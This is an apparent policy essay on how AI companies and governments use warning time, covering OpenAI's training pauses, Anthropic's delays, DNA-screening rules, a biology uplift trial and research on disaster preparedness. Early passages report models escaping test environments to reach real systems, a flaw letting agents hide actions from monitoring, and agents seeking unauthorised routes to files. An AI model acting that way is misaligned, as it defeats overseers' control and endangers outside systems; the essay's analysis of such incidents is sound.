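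Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's security work. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. They found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that neither organisation had verified the repairs.

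### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. For example, a persistent agent without permission to open a file might look for another way in, even though its user would want it to stop and ask.

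OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The release is weak evidence that OpenAI had solved the problem, because the company both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

Delaying a release can protect users, but it would not have prevented the incidents of July and September, which happened while OpenAI was testing or training its models. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it worried about what other people would do with the model. By 2026 a model could attack outside systems before it had any users, so the company also had to interrupt training.

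### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic also had problems with test environments. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to Beijing Business Today. Outside testing partners had set up their networks incorrectly. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

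On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay that was not a response to an incident. The company had postponed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's parameters better against theft and improve its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Smaller-scale research continues.

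Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable, so that people have time to examine the model before it helps build its successor. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about 2 weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming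 the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

These estimates compare a single interruption with rules that apply again to each new model. The six-week delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives, because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime and the later training run can start from a better design. Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it.

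### Changes made and changes promised

By early December 2026, the companies had put some of their new measures into practice and were still planning others. The table includes two changes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November.

| Measure | Company | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wider monitoring of training and tests | OpenAI | in use since August; caught the September escape |
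| Frontier training without live internet access | OpenAI | in use |
| Central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | OpenAI | in use |
| Repairs of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found | OpenAI | complete, according to OpenAI; unverified when the review came out |
| Full safety cases before large training runs | OpenAI | a long-term goal, with early guidelines |
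| Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic | work has begun |
| Better security and alignment before the next pretraining run | Anthropic | in progress, with training due in January |
| 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | Anthropic | announced as an experiment |

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before the September pause ended, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that making these as rigorous as aviation's will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. OpenAI has also promised to advocate international standards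 for deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

### What a longer slowdown would be for

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down but opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause is infeasible, would sacrifice great benefits and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. Companies would use the time to assess their models and improve their safeguards, with independent evaluators working inside each company. His proposed law would also bar a much stronger model from helping to develop later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period.

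The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence within a year or two how to align AI far more capable than people. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, so that the United States can show China it is serious and negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

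Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that careful work solves most safety problems in today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones. OpenAI's experience in September gives this doubt some support. A model got past the company's barriers even though OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening them and had a recent attack to learn from.

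Joshua Achiam, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, raises a different objection, that people who call for a pause lack a clear plan for using the time. This is a fair criticism of the 2023 letter, which proposed rules but no way of judging whether they were good enough. Newer proposals are more specific. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, though they did not ask for an immediate stop.

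A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed a pause that would last only until the government had better rules ready. One set of rules would make companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. Outside auditors would check the shares, while the government learned to measure AI capabilities and adjusted the limits. Another option would limit companies to models that finished training at least nine months earlier for uses such as automating AI research.

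These proposals describe how a slowdown could work, but they can't establish when it should end. OpenAI was able to list the flaws in its test environments, repair them and try to break out again in 11 days. Nobody has a comparable list of problems to solve for aligning AI that is more capable than people, so nobody knows how long that work would take. Amodei and the AI Futures Project are making judgements about research that no one has done yet.

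Competition with China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so even the extra year or two he hopes for could use up their whole lead. He wants to preserve that lead by restricting exports of advanced technology to China while seeking cooperation on safety. Lifland and colleagues say an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If that effect is large, the United States could slow down for longer than its current lead suggests, but a slowdown of many years would still require China's agreement.

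## What was done after AI companies warned about biology

A slowdown would give governments and companies outside the AI industry more time to build defences, but in biology they have already had some time without one. On 25 February 2025 OpenAI warned that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. By December 2026 leading AI companies had added safeguards to their own models, and the US government had issued stricter rules on buying synthetic DNA that won't apply in full until October 2027. Defences that take longer to build, such as masks and disease surveillance, seem to have progressed little. A laboratory trial suggests that AI helped novices less in 2025 than its test scores implied, though newer models may help more.

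### The warnings of 2025

The first warning appeared in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a risk report on a tool that searches the web and writes long answers. OpenAI found that the tool could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help too, and expected them to do so soon.

The warning was a forecast based on written tests, which gave mixed results. Every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. But on a harder test of correcting laboratory procedures, Deep Research scored 28%, compared with 42% for the median expert.

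OpenAI also urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. In April, Toner cited the warning as evidence that the adaptation buffer for this capability had already begun. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" risk level in biology. In July, ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user, became the first OpenAI product at that level, according to Fortune (2025).

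Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Classifiers check conversations and block detailed help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security measures protect the model's parameters from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which makes the parameters hard to steal unnoticed because the file is so large. Anthropic said in the same paper that it had not yet established whether Claude Opus 4 needed these protections. It had begun preparing them when an earlier model was still its newest, so that it could test them before they became necessary.

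Such safeguards gain time only until people can get a comparable model without them. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 10 months in biology, as they do on other tests, an open-weight model comparable to ChatGPT Agent would have appeared between November 2025 and May 2026. The gap may have been smaller. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge in August 2025, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

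### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from suppliers, who make the requested sequence chemically. Screening these orders can stop a criminal regardless of which AI model gave the advice. Companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Governments that took the AI warnings seriously could therefore extend a working defence.

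A supplier verifies who the customer is and uses software to look for *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds one, staff ask whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, as a vaccine laboratory might. Under the American framework of 2024, suppliers could choose their own software and skip the follow-up questions for sequences known to be harmless, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025).

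The largest gap is that some DNA suppliers don't screen orders at all. Suppliers that do screen see only their own orders, so they can't tell what a customer has bought elsewhere. Laboratories can also make DNA themselves with a *benchtop synthesiser*, and that DNA goes unscreened unless the machine has built-in checks.

AI creates a further problem because it can design proteins with sequences unfamiliar to the software. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four programs that developers had recently updated to deal with this. The programs worked well, but he concluded that developers urgently need additional methods as AI improves.

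Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) adds a target for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry meets both targets on time, it will do so five years after OpenAI's warning.

### American rules from 2024 to 2027

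The US government had acted on AI and biology before OpenAI's warning. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which President Biden had requested in an order on AI. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal funding were due to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

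Nine days after that date, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. It told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the health department page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR). The replacement was due in early August 2025. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking the White House science office whether it was considering stricter standards.

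The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for wider screening, describes the changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of sequence screened | 200 nucleotides (DNA letters), with changes due in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides or more |
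| Evidence that screening works | suppliers' own declarations | tests by NIST, the federal standards institute |
| Benchtop synthesisers | rules on their sale | new machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't approved, with limited exceptions |
| Suspicious orders | suppliers asked to report them | verified screening services also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |

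Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubted NIST would get enough money for the large amount of work it must do quickly, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding.

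The new policy doesn't cover private buyers. A supplier with both private and federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for benchtop machines also exclude those already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy them back, but they don't have to.

### Proposals to cover every buyer

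In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Firms that screen compete with firms that save money by not screening. A rule that applied to every firm would remove that disadvantage, much as a global limit on CFCs protected American producers from foreign rivals.

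Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills on screening, but neither had become law when NTI reviewed them in mid-November 2026. NTI wants legislators to combine the bills early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027, and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. On that schedule, mandatory screening would not cover private buyers until at least early 2028.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, before OpenAI's warning. The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. The proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and member governments adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening sooner, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their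 American customers.

### Masks and disease surveillance

Screening does nothing once an outbreak has begun, but masks and surveillance can limit the damage. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that the United States must start building these defences before models speed up biological weapons development.

No government seems to have announced a large purchase of protective equipment or a major expansion of disease surveillance because of the AI warnings. Preparing for other threats would also help, since a mask bought for influenza works against an engineered virus too, but general American preparedness didn't grow either. The CDC's preparedness budget fell slightly in fiscal 2026, and the agency had lost more than a quarter of its staff by May 2026.

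In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* judged that the US biosecurity governance system could not detect and respond to some kinds of threat. Two months later, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devoted whole chapters to detection and readiness and made recommendations for each. These recommendations were still proposals 18 months after OpenAI's warning. In July, the White House published a policy on high-risk biological research that calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy deals with how institutions oversee research but does not address stocking hospitals or finding outbreaks.

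### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The danger may also be smaller, or further away, than OpenAI's test results suggested. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

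Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, which used human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered the work, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

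The main result is weak evidence that AI has no effect, because so few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the share who finished from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three. The result is better evidence against a very large effect, such as AI turning most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks.

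A real attacker would face problems that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use AI better. The participants had four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that the need for hands-on skill is a strong barrier to making biological weapons. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses to make a bomb. One determined person can succeed where an average volunteer fails, and a trial that measures average performance would not detect this. But the case is only limited evidence about biology, because making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses.

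### What the trial implies for newer models

Models have improved since the trial. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 322 practical virology questions. It scored 52%, higher than any human expert who had taken the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

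These results make it more likely that current models would help in a laboratory, but they can't show by how much. The models in Hong and colleagues' trial had also done well on written tests, but their users still struggled with laboratory work. Only another laboratory trial, with newer models and more participants, could give a good estimate. It should include people with some training, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that they may benefit more than novices. People with training can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers.

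Some developers now run their own trials, though these can be much weaker. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's Beam model helped novices plan a biological attack more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it acknowledged a small sample and one extreme result, which leave too much uncertainty for so firm a conclusion.

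### How much of the time was used

Anthropic had its safeguards working within three months of OpenAI's warning, partly because it didn't need anyone else's permission. Developers have updated several screening programs, and Hong and colleagues have measured some of what had been guesswork about novices. The American screening policy has begun but protects few people yet. Europe's law and the bills in Congress are still proposals. The clearest failures to use the warning time are the missed August 2025 deadline and the fact that there has been no visible increase in masks or surveillance.

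Most of the delay in American screening came from deciding on the rules. The government took 18 months to replace an existing framework and allowed 340 days to put the new one into practice. If it had met its deadline for replacing the framework and allowed the same 340 days, the rules would have been in full force by about July 2026, provided NIST could have kept up. That would still have been later than the estimated arrival of open-weight models comparable to ChatGPT Agent, but 15 months earlier than the current plan.

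Hong and colleagues' result may mean that governments have more time than OpenAI suggested. But it is a poor reason to postpone the slower defences, because they are useful even if AI never helps anyone make a weapon. Gronvall considers screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

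## What predicts whether warning time is used

The White House issued its DNA screening rules 15 months late, and probably few voters noticed. Political scientists have studied whether elected officials benefit from preparing for dangers, mostly by looking at natural disasters such as floods and storms, which happen often enough to compare. Their research helps explain why governments waste warning time, but it is less useful for understanding companies or the governments that prepared well.

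### Do voters reward preparation?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with presidential election results across American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. Because some counties always favour one party and some years are bad for whoever is in power, they looked at how the vote changed within each county as its spending changed, after allowing for national swings.

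When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when agencies started and finished a project within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

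The neglected spending seems to have been a very good investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles. In millions of dollars, each dollar of preparedness therefore saved

$$\frac{0.00105\times 47{,}000}{0.01\times 670}\approx 7.37$$

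in a single cycle. A levee goes on working after that, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, reducing them for interest (4% a year) and wear (6% a year). The total came to about $15 for every dollar spent. A later estimate by the US Chamber of Commerce, cited in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), is $13.

The study's margin of error for the $7.37 figure runs from about $1.60 to $13. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less if governments had already built the most urgent ones.

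Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but one of their results suggests that voters may simply reward politicians who send them money. Relief won votes only when it went to individuals, while grants for collective work, such as clearing debris, won none. Less than 1% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether a grant to strengthen someone's roof would win votes too.

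In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after COVID-19 had become less prominent. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted relief put first. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

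People can overstate their support in a survey, so the team also examined actual votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness before voters at general elections. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislative referendums overall. Eleven votes are too few to show that preparedness is unusually popular, and some took place soon after a disaster, but the results are evidence against the idea that voters reject it.

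The two studies are compatible if voters like preparedness but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents exactly what each governor had done, whereas a levee that holds rarely makes the news. Politicians may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in both.

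Doubt about whether preparations work is another possible reason. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, ran an experiment in southern Malawi, which has severe floods almost every year. Participants chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament, whose randomly varied descriptions included whether each had tried to prevent flood damage or help flood victims, and whether the attempt had worked. Participants gave more credit for attempts at relief than for attempts at preparedness, but they valued the two about equally when they knew both had worked. They also became more willing to reward preparedness after seeing several examples of it succeed.

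The evidence on corruption is mixed. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that voters are less willing to pay for prevention if politicians seem to benefit from it. Hartmann found no evidence that corruption explained the doubts in Malawi, and the Americans surveyed by Gilens and colleagues did not consider it a compelling reason to prefer relief.

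### How long attention lasts

Anthony Downs, an American economist, argued in 1972 that public concern follows an *issue-attention cycle*. People ignore a problem, discover it with alarm and enthusiasm, realise what solving it would require, and gradually lose interest. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, though usually more than before people discovered it.

Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak in these changes. Two-thirds of the changes in environmental bodies, for example, came in the 1970s and early 1980s. The peaks came during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

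Activity stayed above its old level afterwards, averaging 66% more after the peak than before in areas that peaked in the middle of the period. An office created during a panic can therefore outlast it, so a panic is a good time to set one up. But a count of offices doesn't measure their budgets. The American preparedness grants created around 2002 still exist, but with about half their original purchasing power.

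In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term *focusing event* for a sudden, harmful event that the public and officials learn about at the same time. Such an event puts a problem on the political agenda, but Birkland found that new policy depends heavily on whether organised experts and campaigners are ready to use the opportunity. Scientists and engineers pressed for buildings that were safer in earthquakes, but fewer advocates did similar work on hurricanes.

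California's spending on levees fits this account. According to Healy and Malhotra, experts called the flood risk in the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and in 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Even in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from most of the work, 67% voted for it.

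Few disasters have this effect. In the county data, heavier damage did not lead to significantly more preparedness spending. Concern faded quickly even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern, though the two surveys asked slightly different questions. Earlier, after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the government had planned to finish stronger levees by 1978, but it postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008. Katrina struck in 2005.

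### The cases compared

Public opinion can't explain why Mozilla repaired Firefox quickly or why chemical companies replaced CFCs. The table compares eight conditions that might lead people to use warning time and gives one case for and one case against each.

| Condition | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| A date nobody can move | Y2K: US agencies had 99.9% of their critical systems ready by December 1999 | Y2K in 1985: the date was just as fixed, but hardly anyone had started |
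| An owner who bears the loss | Firefox: Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its own browser | Ozone: CFC producers bore little of the harm but still replaced the gases |
| Completion that others can check | Y2K: Congress graded each agency in public | US masks: officials could count them, but the government did not restock after 2009 |
| A defence that fits the time available | Munich: fighters and radar already on order arrived within the year | Ventilators: a three-year project begun in 2010 had led to no stockpiled machines by 2020 |
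| Dated obligations | Ozone: the treaty set a date for each cut | DNA screening: the White House missed its own deadline by 15 months |
| Money for upkeep | California: the mobile hospitals decayed once the state stopped paying for upkeep | MERS research: the published vaccine design needed no upkeep |
| Enough people for the slowest step | Open-source software: overstretched maintainers had patched one in eight reported flaws by November 2026 | Hong Kong: the city vaccinated 80% of people aged 30 to 59 but only 18% of those aged 80 and over |
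| No opponent who gains as much | Munich: Czech tanks equipped three of the ten German tank divisions of 1940 | Firefox: rival AI developers kept improving their models, but Mozilla's repairs came first |

Two of these conditions, a defence that can be built in the time available and money for its upkeep, follow almost directly from the definition of productive use, so the cases illustrate them but don't really test them. The ventilator case does show that a build time is a forecast, which the builder may not meet.

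Deadlines seem to work when somebody loses by missing them. Computer systems that weren't fixed by the Y2K deadline could fail, and the Montreal Protocol backed its limits with trade restrictions. The officials who postponed the New Orleans levees, extended the ventilator contract or missed the screening deadline lost little by it. Even the Y2K deadline had hardly any effect until managers began to expect blame or losses.

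The number of people who have to agree may matter as much as anything in the table. Mozilla could repair Firefox by itself, and Anthropic had its biological safeguards running within three months of OpenAI's warning. Screening every DNA order requires agreement among Congress, several agencies, a standards institute and many competing suppliers. Dozens of governments did agree on the Montreal Protocol, but they took 13 years to sign it, and it only halved CFC use.

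These comparisons are weak evidence. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, but this history includes fewer than twenty cases. Because the outcomes are already known, it is easy to find a reason for each one. Dangers that people dealt with early and quietly are mostly missing, because they leave little to study. The conditions also tend to occur together. Y2K, for example, had a fixed date, owners with money at stake and public progress reports, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

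### Restrict AI or prepare for it?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose heavy restrictions on AI in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Limits on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they argue, because the main techniques are public and freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish, and a discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls.

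Kapoor and Narayanan would put resilience first. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and society responded with better browsers, automatic testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. They want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, which have few security staff. They accept that delaying a model's release to test it could give defenders more time if done well.

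One explanation for why governments neglect resilience is that it needs too many people to act. Legislators must provide money, agencies must cooperate, and thousands of local organisations must improve their defences. By contrast, a president can restrict a few companies with one order, and the cost falls on the firms that created the risk. The slow progress on DNA screening fits this explanation well.

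It also exposes a weakness in their advice. Governments had years to restock masks, maintain ventilators and keep trained health workers, and no restriction on technology prevented them. If governments neglect resilience because it is hard to organise, rejecting restrictions will not make it easier. Restriction and preparation can also support each other. Limits on CFCs created a market for substitutes, which then allowed tighter limits. Delaying an AI model does not create such a market by itself, because a hospital doesn't need to buy better security when a release moves from March to September.

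Supporters of slowing AI development reply that some defences, and much safety research, need more time than AI companies now allow. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects to treating temporary delays as worthless. She lists technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

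Her examples show that societies can hold back valuable technologies, but few show people using the time to build protection. The closest is the pause that genetic engineers organised in the 1970s, which led to research guidelines and a ban on some experiments. Another example shows how easily time passes unused. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

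DNA screening is a rough test of both positions. The American rules will apply in full 17 to 23 months after the likely arrival of open-weight models as capable in biology as ChatGPT Agent. A restriction would have had to last that long to cover the gap. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that no government could have managed that, especially since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But if the White House had met its deadline, a delay of two to eight months could have been enough.

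The arrival dates are estimates, and the rules cover only buyers with federal funding. Still, the calculation suggests that a few months of warning are much more useful to a government that decides on time.

Safety research is harder to judge. Unlike OpenAI's repairs to its test environments, research on controlling AI far more capable than people has no list of faults to work through, so researchers can't check when they have finished. Being able to check this helped the Y2K programmers. More time might still be essential for safety research, but the historical cases give little reason to assume that researchers would finish within any particular delay.

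### What a useful restriction would contain

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the only AI restriction in the table that was planned from the start around other people's preparations, and the company adopted it voluntarily. The design below is inferred from that release and the older cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Suppose a government delays the general release of an AI model for six months because the model can find flaws in the software that controls water supplies. "Installing patches at 90% of the 400 largest water companies before the release" would be a better statement of purpose than "giving water companies time to prepare", because nobody could show that the vaguer goal had failed.

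Somebody then has to be responsible for each step. The software supplier would write the patch, a named manager at each company would install it, and the water regulator would count how many had done so. When OpenAI delayed GPT-2, it named research partners but did not assign tasks to any email provider or newspaper.

Each step also needs a date. Security researchers, for example, give suppliers 90 days to fix a reported flaw, and sometimes 30 more. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory behind this practice, which is that the best deadline is long enough for the supplier to write a patch and short enough to make it start. It also explains that defenders' head start is shrinking because attackers with AI can find the same flaw independently, and can turn a published patch into an attack within hours instead of days or weeks.

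The government should identify the slowest step before it chooses the length of the delay. If each company needs 15 days of an engineer's time to install and test the patch, 400 companies need 6,000 days of work. Six months have about 125 working days, so finishing in that time would take 48 qualified engineers. With only 12, the work would take two years. The government would then have to pay for more engineers, protect fewer companies or accept that six months is too short. Project Glasswing's first budget went mostly toward using the model, although patching turned out to be the slowest step.

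Finally, an independent body should review progress in public, perhaps every two months. It could publish the number of protected water companies without naming the others, since a list of unpatched companies would help attackers. Publishing results might also make preparation more rewarding for politicians, if Hartmann's finding about visible success applies outside Malawi.

The reviewers' hardest decision would be what to do about missed targets. Extending the restriction after every missed target would give more time to slow suppliers and to any AI company that profits from keeping a competitor's model off the market. But if the restriction always ended on schedule, customers would suffer for the supplier's delay. A reasonable compromise is a fixed end date with one short extension, which the reviewers would have to justify in public. A narrow purpose and an end date would also partly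 answer Kapoor and Narayanan, who ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

The reviewers would also need to know who the restriction is still delaying. Commey recommends estimating how soon each group of attackers and defenders could get a comparable model elsewhere. If such a model became free to download in the second month, holding back the original would no longer protect the water companies. The government should then lift the restriction and keep paying the engineers.
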